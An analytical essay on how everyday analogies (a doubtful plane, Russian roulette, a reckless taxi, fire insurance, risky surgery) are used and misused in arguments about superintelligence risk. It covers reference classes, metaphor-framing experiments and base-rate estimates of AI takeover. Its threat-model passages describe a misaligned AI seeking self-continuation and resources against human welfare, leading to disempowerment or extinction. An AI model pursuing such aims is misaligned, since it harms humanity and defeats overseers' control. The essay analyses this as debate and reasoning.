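# Judging competing everyday analogies in arguments about AI risk

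## The everyday comparisons and the choice they describe

People who disagree about the danger of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often argue by comparing it with risks from ordinary life. The philosopher Nick Bostrom began his working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) by writing that developing superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at almost every mental task, "is not like playing Russian roulette". He thought it was more like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He was answering, among others, the essay *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (Hunt and Yampolskiy, 2023).

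The two comparisons lead to opposite advice. Nobody should play Russian roulette, whereas a patient with a failing heart may do well to accept even a dangerous operation. Bostrom grants that launching superintelligence carries substantial risk, and he thinks his conclusion holds even on very pessimistic assumptions about it. His comparison differs in the condition of the person taking the risk, since a roulette player can refuse to play and stay healthy, but his patient is already ill.

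### Five comparisons

Three other comparisons belong to the same debate: a doubtful plane, a reckless taxi driver and a house that might burn down.

The plane analogy first appeared in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023), a guest essay in the *New York Times* on 24 March 2023. Yuval Harari is a historian, and Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin founded the Center for Humane Technology. They asked readers to suppose that half the engineers who built an airplane tell the boarding passengers it has a 10 percent chance of crashing and killing everyone on it, and whether anyone would still board. They took the 10 percent from a survey about future AI risk, and accused technology companies of racing "to put all of humanity on that plane". A passenger can only board or stay behind, but the three writers did not want to stop AI permanently. They wanted companies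 to deploy it no faster than cultures can safely absorb it, and they called on world leaders to "buy time".

A player of Russian roulette who loads one round into a six-chamber revolver has a one-in-six chance of dying. In *Nautilus* magazine in August 2023, Hunt and Yampolskiy argued that the odds with superintelligence are far worse, and that even a safer kind of AI would mean playing the game "with a live round in almost every chamber". They believe that nobody can control an AI able to improve itself, because people would have to explain and predict its choices and then verify both the explanations and the predictions, which they cannot reliably do for a mind far beyond their own. They concluded that the world should pause now. Bostrom also traces the roulette comparison to remarks that the computer scientist Stuart Russell made in Geneva in 2024.

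The taxi comparison comes from Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) asks the reader to imagine riding in a taxi with two close family members as a bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. Häggström then turns to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in August 2025 had yet to release GPT-5, and lists several ways in which Altman's situation differs from the driver's. He concludes more broadly that the leading AI companies act wrongly when they build ever more powerful systems without being able to give meaningful guarantees that these will not one day kill everyone.

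The house fire comparison is older, and the people who used it asked for much less. Households buy fire insurance because the chance of a fire is not negligible, even if they don't expect one. By the same reasoning, people can support "a modest investment in AI safety research" without thinking the risk is high. This argument appears in *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, an undated article that draws on a 2015 poll, from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The institute used the same sentence in a longer introduction, *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, where it also said it was best to speed up safety research and leave the pace of the technology alone. The astronomer Martin Rees had already applied an insurer's reasoning to asteroids in the New Statesman (2014). He multiplied the probability of an impact by its consequences,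 the way a premium is set, and concluded that it was worth spending a billion dollars a year to reduce the risk.

Finally, Bostrom describes a patient with advanced coronary artery disease. Without treatment, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but rising daily risk of a fatal cardiac event. Bypass surgery carries a much higher risk of immediate death but brings many years of better health if it succeeds. Bostrom says that whether and when to operate depends on factors such as the patient's tolerance for risk and the prospect of finding a more skilful surgeon. From calculations based on this comparison, he concludes that people now alive should often accept even a high probability of catastrophe for the sake of superintelligence.

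Bostrom himself points out limits to that conclusion. His calculations leave out future generations, and in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he adds a note that "other important factors" would affect which timing is best all things considered. In the working paper he calls it "clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, but in the forum version he calls this only "plausible". Häggström, who made the taxi comparison, was still appalled. In *Full speed ahead!*, a 2026 reply, he objected among other things that Bostrom said nothing about consent.

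### The choice itself

The plane and patient analogies are about whether, when and how to build AI that surpasses people at most mental tasks, a decision without a close precedent. The Future of Life Institute describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as researchers' term for a system that would outperform humans at nearly every cognitive task. Superintelligence usually means something further beyond human ability, though Bostrom declines to draw an exact line because his argument does not depend on one. The step from AGI to superintelligence might be short. As I. J. Good pointed out in 1965, designing AI is itself a mental task, so a system that was better at it than people could design a better successor, which could then do the same.

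The feared catastrophe is a loss of control. Häggström sets out the case in two parts. First, it is possible, perhaps soon, to build a machine vastly superior to people in the abilities that matter for taking over the world. Second, unless its builders align its goals with human values, the machine may develop very different goals and put them ahead of human welfare. Some aims, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, would help it achieve almost any final goal, and pursuing them could bring it into conflict with people. The argument does not depend on malice. In the Future of Life Institute's example, someone in charge of a hydroelectric project floods an anthill without bearing any grudge against ants.

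Extinction is the worst outcome on this account, but not the only one. The survey behind the plane comparison also included "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", a future in which people survive but lose their say over what happens. Bostrom thinks it is far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with human interests, would kill everyone.

Experts disagree sharply about how seriously to take the risk from AI. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues for less alarm because any path to extinction through rogue AI would pass a number of checkpoints, which would help people notice when a hypothetical risk was becoming a pressing one. In his 2025 talk *ASI existential risk*, the scientist Michael Nielsen acknowledges that many people find a rogue AI implausible but thinks they are wrong to dismiss the danger for that reason. He sees the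 deeper problem as the power that superintelligence would confer, together with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. The everyday comparisons cannot settle this dispute. Each depends on a disaster having some real chance of happening, so none is useful to a person who puts that chance at zero.

The hoped-for benefits are as large as the feared harms. Bostrom expects that superintelligence could cure all diseases and restore the old to youthful health. It could also help people avoid wars and counter new biological weapons. Harari and colleagues are alarmed about AI, but they grant that it could help defeat cancer and find solutions to the climate and energy crises. They compare these benefits to a tall building, whose height doesn't matter if its foundation gives way.

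The broad options are to proceed, slow down, pause, or never build such systems. Few people in this debate hold a pure version of any of these positions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, come closest to "never". According to Bostrom, they propose a treaty with no time limit against advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better algorithms, but they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. An online supplement to the book, *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, supports taking justified risks and says it does not demand mathematical proof of safety; it objects that the danger is extreme.

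Hunt and Yampolskiy want a pause, and would have supported OpenAI if it had stopped work on more powerful language models and put all its computing power into aligning AIs of limited capability. Even Bostrom, who uses the comparison to a surgical patient, allows for a pause, though a later and shorter one. He recommends moving quickly until AGI is within reach, then being ready to slow down before deploying it in full ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). So people who use opposite comparisons do not always want opposite things, and some of their disagreement is about timing.

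It is also unclear who would choose. Superintelligence may arrive through many gradual advances with no single launch, and Bostrom stresses that nobody has full control over the timing. A company with a lead over its rivals could use some of that lead for extra precautions. A government could impose a moratorium on the companies in its territory, or several governments could agree on a prohibition, and each of these routes has its own dangers.

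The choice has moved much closer over the past decade. The Future of Life Institute reports that the median guess among AI researchers at a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico was that human-level AI would arrive by 2045. Ten years later, Häggström found that many experts expected superintelligence in less than ten years. According to Häggström, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" perhaps as soon as late 2026, or maybe a few years after that. The leading companies are already building towards it, so the first option, to proceed, is what will happen if nobody makes a decision.

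### Source cases, target cases and reference classes

An analogy's *source case* is the familiar situation it starts from, such as the flight or the operation. Its *target case* is the situation someone applies it to, which here is the building of advanced AI. Bostrom and his opponents are discussing the same target case but disagree about which source case resembles it.

A *reference class* is a set of past cases to which, someone claims, a new case belongs. The *base rate* is the frequency of an outcome within that class. Suppose 1,000 patients had a certain heart operation and 30 of them died of it. These patients form a reference class in which the base rate of death is 3 percent. Suppose also that 100 of them were over eighty, and 12 of those died. A patient of eighty-five belongs to this smaller class too, where the base rate is 12 percent, so the 3 percent figure understates that patient's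 risk. Even with perfect records, someone has to decide which past cases to include in the reference class.

Nobody has such records for superintelligence, because nobody has launched one before. People look for a reference class anyway. Hunt and Yampolskiy appeal to past encounters between much stronger and much weaker beings, in which the weaker were generally crushed or subjugated. The Future of Life Institute considered earlier technologies a poor guide, because none could outsmart its makers. It looked instead to human evolution, reasoning that people control the planet because they are the smartest creatures on it and might lose control if they no longer were.

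The Future of Life Institute collected precedents on both sides of the question of when such AI might arrive. The founders of AI research expected ten people to make a significant advance over the summer of 1956, and the world still lacks flying cars. But the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard invented the nuclear chain reaction. Superhuman AI seems far off when grouped with inventions that enthusiasts promised too early, and close when grouped with those that eminent scientists dismissed too soon.

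Advice can change with the comparison in the same way. Someone who compares advanced AI to a plane that its own engineers distrust will decide against going ahead, while someone who compares it to an operation on a dying patient may decide to accept the risk. Both responses are reasonable for the situations described. How can anyone tell which comparison to follow when they lead to opposite advice?

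## What an analogy can and cannot show

It helps to know what someone wants to prove with an analogy before asking whether advanced AI is more like a plane of doubtful safety or a dying patient. An analogy can explain an idea well and still be useless as a forecast. It can also support a choice without providing any evidence about the size of the risk.

### Four uses

Some analogies only explain. The FrameWorks Institute researches how to communicate about social issues, and its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) lists metaphors it tested on members of the public. One compares an AI system to a filmgoer who can guess how a romantic comedy will end. Both have learned patterns from earlier examples, and both may have picked up prejudices from them too, such as the idea that villains have a certain look. The comparison succeeds if listeners understand how bias gets into AI and could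 explain it without mentioning films, even though AI systems and filmgoers are otherwise very different.

Other analogies show that something is possible. Nate Soares compares the training of AI with human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that passed on more of their genes, but the humans who resulted do not try to pass on as many genes as they can. This one example refutes the claim that selecting for a goal must produce a mind that wants that goal. Evolution does not need to resemble machine learning in any other way for the example to refute that claim.

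Soares, however, used the comparison to support a forecast that AI's abilities will at some point leap ahead and its alignment will turn out to be shallow. An argument that something will or may happen in the target case because it happened in the source case is a *predictive analogy*, and "will" needs far more support than "may". A forecast of this kind is well supported only if the source case happened as described and the target shares whatever caused the outcome. Cases that turned out differently must also count. The same standard applies to Hunt and Yampolskiy's appeal to past encounters between stronger and weaker beings.

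Finally, someone using a *decision analogy* takes a risk as given and argues that accepting or refusing it would be right because the same choice is right in the source case. The plane analogy, for example, succeeds if refusing to board is correct and building superintelligence does not differ from boarding in any way that would change that verdict.

### What the plane, the revolver and the operation assume

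The roulette and surgery comparisons are also decision analogies, and in all three the probability of disaster comes from outside the analogy. Harari and colleagues took their 10 percent from a survey, and the plane story adds no evidence for it. Someone who thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in a million can agree that nobody should board the doubtful plane, and then point out that people sensibly board ordinary planes every day. Hunt and Yampolskiy argue that the odds are terrible because a mind far beyond our own is difficult to predict, and that argument would be just as strong without the roulette comparison.

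The plane analogy can refute a bad reason for not worrying about AI. Suppose someone dismisses the danger because a catastrophe probably won't happen. That reasoning relies on a principle like "people may ignore a small chance of disaster". If the principle allows no exceptions, one clear counterexample refutes it. The doubtful plane is one, since nobody should board it even though it has a 90 percent chance of landing safely. Häggström's taxi is another, with a 1 percent risk, at least when the gain is only five minutes.

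The operation is a counterexample to the opposite principle, that nobody should ever accept a substantial risk of death. The two lessons are compatible, but neither is enough to determine which risks are worth taking.

### Why an invented case can count

The plane that half its engineers distrust is imaginary, but it can still bear on a real decision. The philosopher Trudy Govier explained how in *Analogies and Missing Premises* (1989), where she distinguished inductive analogies from what she called a priori analogies.

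An inductive analogy draws a prediction from a real case. Govier's example is the argument that people can abolish war because they abolished slavery. Its strength depends on whether slavery really ended, whether citizens' movements did much to end it, and whether war resembles slavery in the ways that help or hinder such movements. A historian could refute the argument by showing that slavery ended for other reasons.

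An a priori analogy ends in a decision about how to describe or treat something, and its source case can be invented. Govier cites Judith Jarvis Thomson, who imagined a violinist able to survive only while attached to another person's body. Thomson argued that this person has no duty to stay attached, and that a pregnant woman likewise has no duty to keep a fetus alive, even if the fetus is a full human being. The violinist case does not need to have happened, because Thomson claims only that there would be no duty if it did, and that pregnancy is relevantly similar.

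Govier sets out the form of the argument like this:

1. A has features x, y and z.
2. B has features x, y and z.
3. A is W.
4. Therefore, B is W.

In the plane comparison, A is boarding, B is building superintelligence, and W is "wrong to go ahead with". The shared features might be that everyone aboard could die, that people who know the machine well put the chance of this at one in ten, and that staying behind is safe. The plane doesn't have to exist, but anyone who uses the comparison has to show that the AI decision has all three features. Bostrom would deny that it has the third, because the patient in his analogy is already ill.

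So an arguer who invents the source case has fewer facts to establish, but still has some. Marcello Guarini, in a commentary on Govier's work, points out that at least some of her a priori examples have a strong empirical dimension. Bostrom's comparison does too. His patient can be imaginary, but the argument still depends on whether superintelligence would in fact cure the diseases of people now alive.

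Logicians disagree about whether an a priori analogy contains a hidden general rule that everything with features x, y and z is W. Adding the rule makes the argument deductively valid, but it also makes the source case unnecessary, since the verdict on B then follows from the rule and B's features alone. Govier resisted the addition, partly because such a rule is often harder to believe than the conclusion it supports. The philosopher Bruce Waller regards these arguments as deductive. Govier (2002) later replied in *Should a priori analogies be regarded as deductive arguments?* that people arrive at the rule after they accept the verdict in the source case. They ask why they accept it, propose a principle that would explain it, and look for counterexamples.

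In the plane analogy, the principle "Never accept a 10 percent chance of death" would explain why nobody should board, but it would also forbid a risky operation that is a dying patient's only hope of survival. Adding "when you could safely stay where you are" avoids that problem. It also shows that the two sides need to argue about whether people could safely stay where they are.

Even a good a priori analogy supports its conclusion only if other things are equal, as James Freeman (2013) shows with one of Govier's examples. A newspaper reader had argued that non-smokers should not have to breathe smoke from a smoker's lungs, any more than diners should have to eat half-chewed food from a stranger's plate. Freeman thinks some further reason could conceivably override this conclusion. A traveller might likewise be right to board even the doubtful plane if a wildfire were closing in on the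 airfield.

### Two meanings of "plausible"

People often say that a predictive analogy makes its conclusion plausible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) distinguishes two meanings of "plausible". The first is that a hypothesis has passed an initial screening and is worth investigating, with no claim about how probable it is. The second is a degree of belief in the hypothesis, which can be written as a probability.

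The encyclopedia's example from pharmacology fits the first meaning. In 1934 Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds as treatments for spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He conjectured that it might also share morphine's narcotic effects. Tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people showed that it was an effective painkiller. The curled tails were a good reason to run those tests, which were still needed to show that the drug relieved pain.

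It is hard to get from the first meaning to the second by counting similarities, because it is hard to decide which similarities are relevant. John Stuart Mill thought that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds some probability to the conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein noticed that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of the same colour commonly gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect the same of congruent lines. According to the encyclopedia, nobody has formulated an acceptable general rule for drawing conclusions from analogies, and there is no promising candidate.

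The comparison with evolution can give researchers a good reason to check whether trained AI systems acquire goals that nobody intended, but it does not establish whether the chance of this is 10 percent or 50. Plausibility in the weaker sense may be enough to justify spending some money on safety research, but applying the plane comparison to AI requires at least a rough idea of the odds.

### Barnett's objection and the replies

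In 2024 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that people should largely stop relying on analogies in arguments about AI risk. He had collected ten examples, comparing AI to things such as an alien species, an octopus, an engineered virus and the spirits that a sorcerer summons. He accepted three uses for such comparisons: explaining a new concept, evoking a picture of what the speaker has in mind, and supplying an example from a reference class. He considered the first two generally bad as arguments, even if they are useful for communication. He thought the third was weak until someone had searched for all relevant cases and worked out a base rate.

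Much of Barnett's complaint was that people choose analogies selectively. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI risk, had repeated a comparison she heard on a podcast, in which developing AI is like raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. The animal may be charming when young, but as an adult it could tear its keepers' faces off however well they treat it. Barnett asked why the animal should be a chimpanzee when a golden retriever would do equally well. He granted that the chimpanzee illustrates the logical possibility of misalignment, but he saw no strong reason to prefer it to the dog as a guide to what is likely.

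His question is a standard one in the study of argument. In *Analogical Arguments*, Macagno, Walton and Tindale cite four critical questions for testing an analogy. The last is whether some other case also resembles the source case but has the opposite outcome. The golden retriever is such a case. *AI is Like…*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, surveys 55 analogies for AI, so there are plenty more to find.

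Choosing examples selectively is a problem when estimating how common something is, but not when refuting a universal claim. A speaker can refute the claim that any animal raised with kindness grows up safe by pointing to one that didn't, even though golden retrievers do. But an estimate of how often hand-reared animals turn on their keepers has to count the retrievers too.

Barnett also worried that analogies give the false impression that we have a specific, credible model of AI. When he hears "alien", he thinks of a being that shares no history or social concepts with people and may be bent on exterminating them. The two sides disagree about whether future AI will have those properties, but a listener may assume it will just from hearing the word, even if the speaker never meant to claim that.

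Barnett's critics replied that analogies are a fast way to find out where people disagree. In the conversation about chimpanzees, Cotra also discussed the view that AI is a tool like Google Maps. She said the comparison fails because a person worked out what Google Maps should do and wrote code to make it do that, while nobody produces modern AI systems that way. Within a few sentences, the conversation had moved to how engineers make AI, which people can investigate. Barnett answered that the Google Maps comparison poorly represented what thoughtful optimists believe. That may be so, but he was objecting to which view Cotra chose to answer, and the comparison still located a real disagreement.

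Another critic thought it was a mistake to rank comparisons by overall resemblance. Language models are very unlike mattresses, but comparing the two could still illustrate some point well.

Barnett had described the AIs he expected as "born directly into our society", fluent in human languages, befriending people and filling roles shaped for humans, and he called this a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. His critics' sharpest reply was that this description was reassuring because of an unstated comparison with children. When an analogy is stated openly, listeners can at least see what to challenge. Barnett, who prefers detailed models to analogies of any kind, protested that the passage was deliberately evocative and not meant as an argument, and he added a note to his post saying so.

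The critics were right about extrapolation in general, whatever he meant by the passage. A forecaster who extends a trend from today's language models to much more capable systems has to assume that the later systems will resemble the earlier ones in whatever drives the trend. That assumption is also a judgement of similarity and needs to be defended like any other.

### Do metaphors change people's minds?

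Barnett fears that analogies put pictures in people's heads without their noticing, and psychologists have tested something close to this. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report about rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and half that it was a virus infecting the city, but the crime figures were the same. Asked what Addison should do, 74 percent of the beast group proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56 percent of the virus group. The others favoured social reform. Only 15 students said the metaphor had influenced their answer, and most pointed to the statistics.

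In a second experiment, a single word ("beast" or "virus") produced a similar gap of 71 to 54 percent. The word had no such effect when people supplied a synonym for it before reading a report that left the metaphor out. In a further test, the metaphor influenced what participants chose to investigate next when it opened the report, but not when it came at the end. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by organising the information that follows it. In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), they reported that the effect persisted when people chose from a list of policies.

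Other researchers could not reproduce this. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran four experiments with a list of five policies and added a neutral version of the report that called crime a "problem". In two experiments, they also asked for people's preferences before the reading. They found no effect of the metaphor in any of the four, the largest of which had 1,026 participants. Reading about crime increased support for enforcement, whichever word the report used. In the first experiment, average support rose from 1.16 to 1.44 on a scale from 0 to 2.

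Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, blamed one item on the list, neighbourhood watch programmes, which people had rated as closer to enforcement in 2011 but closer to reform in 2014. Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified the item and combined data from Steen and colleagues' largest experiment with their own new data. With the new classification, 34.0 percent of the beast readers and 29.6 percent of the virus readers chose enforcement. This evidence is fragile because the difference is reversed under the old classification.

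A second new experiment avoided the problem by offering 521 people only two options, more street patrols or better education. Among people who read that crime was a beast, 61.0 percent chose patrols, compared with 53.4 percent of those who read that it was a virus. Metaphors probably shift opinions about crime, but by much less than the original 18 points. In the same experiment, Republicans and Democrats differed by about 22 points.

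Experiments on AI have mainly tested whether it matters if a system is described as an actor or as a tool. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025), 122 students read about a medical chatbot whose advice put several people in hospital. One version of the story said the chatbot made an error, and the other treated it as a company's instrument. Average blame for the AI was almost the same in both groups, at 49.9 and 49.1 out of 100. The wording made a difference only in combination with experience. Students who had used AI little blamed it more when the story presented it as an actor. This result needs to be replicated because the sample was small.

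Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, with 815 participants in the United States. Most read several pages about either language models or recommendation systems, in human-like wording ("how they think") or plainer terms ("the mechanisms behind them"), and answered questions before and after. The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how well two rival hypotheses fit the data, so they could find evidence that an effect was absent. Across both technologies, the evidence favoured no meaningful difference on twelve of thirteen measures, including fear of losing control to AI. The study could not rule out small effects or effects that build up over years of exposure.

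A separate group of 97 people read articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI. They became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing could make it safe, although the results on loss of control were inconclusive. Hou and colleagues suggest that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. But the articles also contained comparisons, including one between AI and the power of nuclear weapons, so the study cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the comparisons. None of these experiments used a decision analogy, so it is still unknown how far the doubtful plane or the dying patient would move people's views on AI.

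## Why trading comparisons does not settle the argument

People who argue about AI with everyday comparisons rarely stop at one each. One person brings up the doubtful plane, another answers with the dying patient, the first responds with another comparison, and they can go on like this for a long time without addressing AI itself.

### An exchange of four comparisons

Suppose Anna thinks companies should stop building towards superintelligence, and Ben thinks they should carry on. Anna compares building it to boarding a plane that has a one-in-ten chance of crashing and killing everyone aboard. She asserts that this risk is too high, which is true for the passengers, but she has not argued that people who decline to build superintelligence are as safe as passengers who stay in the terminal.

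Ben says building AI is more like heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He is right that such a patient may accept a risk well above 10 percent, but he has not shown that humanity is in the patient's condition. If Anna's comparison fails, some difference between boarding a plane and building AI must explain why, and Ben has not said what it is.

Anna answers that surgeons have done the operation thousands of times, whereas nobody has ever launched a superintelligence, so going ahead is closer to Russian roulette. Her remark about surgeons is the first real argument in the conversation, because it names a difference that might matter. But Russian roulette doesn't fit her argument, since its odds are known and she was complaining that nobody knows the odds. She has also raised the risk from 10 percent to about 17 percent without new evidence, and removed the benefit, because surviving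 roulette doesn't improve a player's health the way a successful operation does.

Ben replies with vaccination. Healthy people rightly accept a tiny risk of a serious reaction to protect themselves from a disease they might catch later. In this comparison the risk is far smaller than in the last one, and the patient is healthy instead of dying, but again Ben has given no evidence about AI to justify the changes. Vaccines also reach the public after trials on volunteers, and Ben hasn't said what would replace those trials for superintelligence.

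Anna and Ben agree about all four everyday cases. Both would stay off the plane, consent to the operation, refuse the revolver and take the vaccine. They still disagree about AI as much as they did at the start, and either could offer a fifth comparison.

This is *reference-class tennis*, an exchange in which each side answers the other's comparison with a rival one and neither explains why its own fits better. Anna nearly got out of it with her remark about surgeons. If she had stopped there, Ben would have had to explain why experience doesn't matter, or how anyone could get it before the launch.

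### Where the term comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky used the term in 2012, in an online debate with Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky had criticised Yudkowsky's institute for neglecting the difference between an AI that acts as an agent and one that serves as a tool. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out a route and leaves the driver to decide whether to take it. He expected advanced AI to develop in the same way, because software usually does. Yudkowsky replied that some software acts without waiting for a person to decide, such as the software that adjusts a car's fuel mix and the trading programs that place orders within microseconds.

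Yudkowsky also objected to the form of the argument, writing that the number of available analogies is unlimited and everyone has a different favourite. The economist Robin Hanson preferred the farming and industrial revolutions, which suggested a future of many competing AIs living close to subsistence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred the steady exponential improvement of computer chips, which suggested that technology would go on benefiting humanity. Yudkowsky said he could disagree usefully with Bostrom because they took a particular design and discussed what would happen if someone built it.

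Later in the thread he said three things distinguish the game: each player has a favourite class, the new case differs from the members of that class more than they differ from each other, and the player cites the class to close the discussion, claiming that things always happen that way. His ancient example was Plato's *Phaedo*, where Socrates argues that waking comes from sleeping, that life and death are opposites in the same way, and that the living must therefore come from the dead.

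Another participant objected that Yudkowsky was playing too, because declaring that AI can be judged only by detailed argument, and not by the record of similar cases, puts it in a class of his own choosing. The participant called this scoring an "ace" while pretending not to play. Yudkowsky replied that by this logic atheism is a religion and bald is a hair colour. The critic also noted that Yudkowsky's definition includes being wrong and refusing to listen, so nobody who reasons well from past cases could count as playing. If the label is used loosely, it becomes an insult for anyone who mentions past cases.

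I think that objection is partly right.

Anyone who says that only detailed reasoning works here is making a claim about which methods succeed, and should give some evidence for it, such as how well detailed reasoning about earlier inventions turned out. But a detailed argument has steps that an opponent can challenge individually. Karnofsky asked for examples of existing algorithms that developers could not make safe by the tool approach and so had to prove safe before running. Another reader suggested cryptographic libraries and the space shuttle's navigation software. Examples like these can move the discussion forward even if people never agree on which class AI belongs to.

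Hanson and Yudkowsky had a similar argument in 2008, in a blog debate later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). They disagreed about whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that a small project would overtake the rest of the world. Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, whose team built computer tools meant to help it build better tools. The team gave a famous demonstration in 1968, lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson asked why anyone should expect a small team of AIs to take over the world when Engelbart's team had come nowhere near doing so.

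Hanson (2008) argued in *Abstraction, Not Analogy* that similarity depends on the purpose. A hammer and a mask may have the same texture and colours, which matters to someone choosing wall art but not to someone carrying them around. He thought research on economic growth had identified the features that matter for AI, and that AI resembled the arrival of humans, farming and industry in those features. In *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008), Yudkowsky replied that he was flabbergasted that anyone would compare a self-improving AI to the computer mouse, and that grouping AI with humans, farming and industry came very close to assuming the conclusion.

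Hanson and Yudkowsky made more progress when they discussed why Engelbart had failed. Hanson argued that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community. Yudkowsky stressed how quickly a competitor's output improves the competitor itself, and thought this explained why human brains took over and Engelbart's team did not. These are rival causal explanations, and evidence could favour one of them.

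### One case, many classes

Even someone with no preferred reference class has to choose one. John Venn described the difficulty in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Any individual has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes, which may have different base rates. This is the *reference class problem*. Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics.

That advice often gives no answer. The eighty-five-year-old patient from the earlier example belongs to a class, patients over eighty, in which 12 percent died of the operation. Suppose the surgeon has lost 1 percent of patients but has never operated on anyone over eighty. The narrowest class, this surgeon's patients over eighty, is empty, and the death rates in the two wider classes differ by a factor of twelve. In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argued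 that people who do not define probability as a frequency face the same difficulty.

According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025), statistical tools can keep the reference class problem small when statisticians make many predictions at once, but they cannot solve it for an individual case. The tools can therefore help an insurer with a million customers, but not someone who wants the odds for the first superintelligence.

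In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Zach Freitas-Groff tried to find out how much the choice of reference class matters for AI. He collected past frequencies that might serve as a starting point for estimating the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction, and adjusted most of them to a fifty-year period.

| Reference class | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
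| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons | 0 | 0.056% | 0.005% |
| AI systems up to 2023 | 0 | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Serious defects in products such as cars and drugs | almost 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.61% | 6.33% | 3.9% |
| Newly intelligent or invasive species | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |

The mean for species is more than a thousand times the mean for known extinction threats. Freitas-Groff combined the classes in different ways and got overall estimates of the risk of extinction by 2070 ranging from one in 10,000 to one in six, the risk in Russian roulette. Even the kind of average made a large difference. The ordinary weighted average across classes was 3.75 percent, but the geometric mean, which very low estimates pull down much further, was about 0.03 percent.

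The estimates for species show that people can agree on the facts and still reach very different answers, depending on which species they count. About half of all species of megafauna, the very large animals, died out shortly after humans arrived. If humans are the only newly intelligent species counted, the extinction rate is 50 percent. But there are eight species of great ape, and as far as Freitas-Groff knew, none of the others had caused an extinction. Averaging over all eight gives 6.25 percent, and averaging over some 450 species of primate gives 0.11 percent.

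Past inventions pose another difficulty because none of them has wiped out humanity. A frequency of zero would imply that no invention ever could, so Freitas-Groff started from a standard statistical assumption called a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior. After humanity has survived *n* inventions, the probability that the next one wipes it out is 0.5/(*n* + 1). That is 6.25 percent after seven inventions and about 0.6 percent after 81, so the estimate depends heavily on whether someone counts a few broad categories of threatening invention or many individual ones.

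He also estimated the share of humanity's resources that AI might come to control, with figures ranging from 5 to 60 percent, far above most of his figures for extinction. He called the exercise rough and did not present it as definitive. The row for AI systems is now the most outdated, because the systems of 2023 were much weaker than today's.

### Four remedies

Forecasters have to choose a class, but they can make it harder to choose one for the answer it gives. The simplest remedy is to list all the members of a class before checking how they turned out. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, describe how the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, by analogy with Milford Haven in Wales. Officials considered Milford Haven the most comparable site and looked at no others, although it had not been operating long enough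 to show that it was safe. In 1996 the tanker *Sea Empress* ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil. A complete list guards against this kind of selection. A list of hand-reared animals would include both the golden retriever and the chimpanzee, but it would not show whether hand-reared animals are the right class for AI.

To settle the argument, people need to show that the cases they group together share a cause. Yudkowsky illustrated this in the 2008 debate with Socrates and the hemlock. An observer might predict Socrates' death because other people died after drinking hemlock, or because of what the poison does to the junctions between nerves and muscles. Someone who understands the chemistry can make the prediction without having seen anyone drink hemlock, and can also say which differences between drinkers would matter.

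Applying this remedy to the megafauna means asking what killed them. Freitas-Groff concedes that disease, predation and over-harvesting may have no counterpart in AI. But he answers that all three are ways a species expands without regard to its neighbours, and that an AI might use resources with the same disregard. This gives a sceptic a specific claim to deny. But people can disagree about causes too. In a comment on *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, Hanson warned that what looks like a surface resemblance to one person may look causal to another who understands different abstractions.

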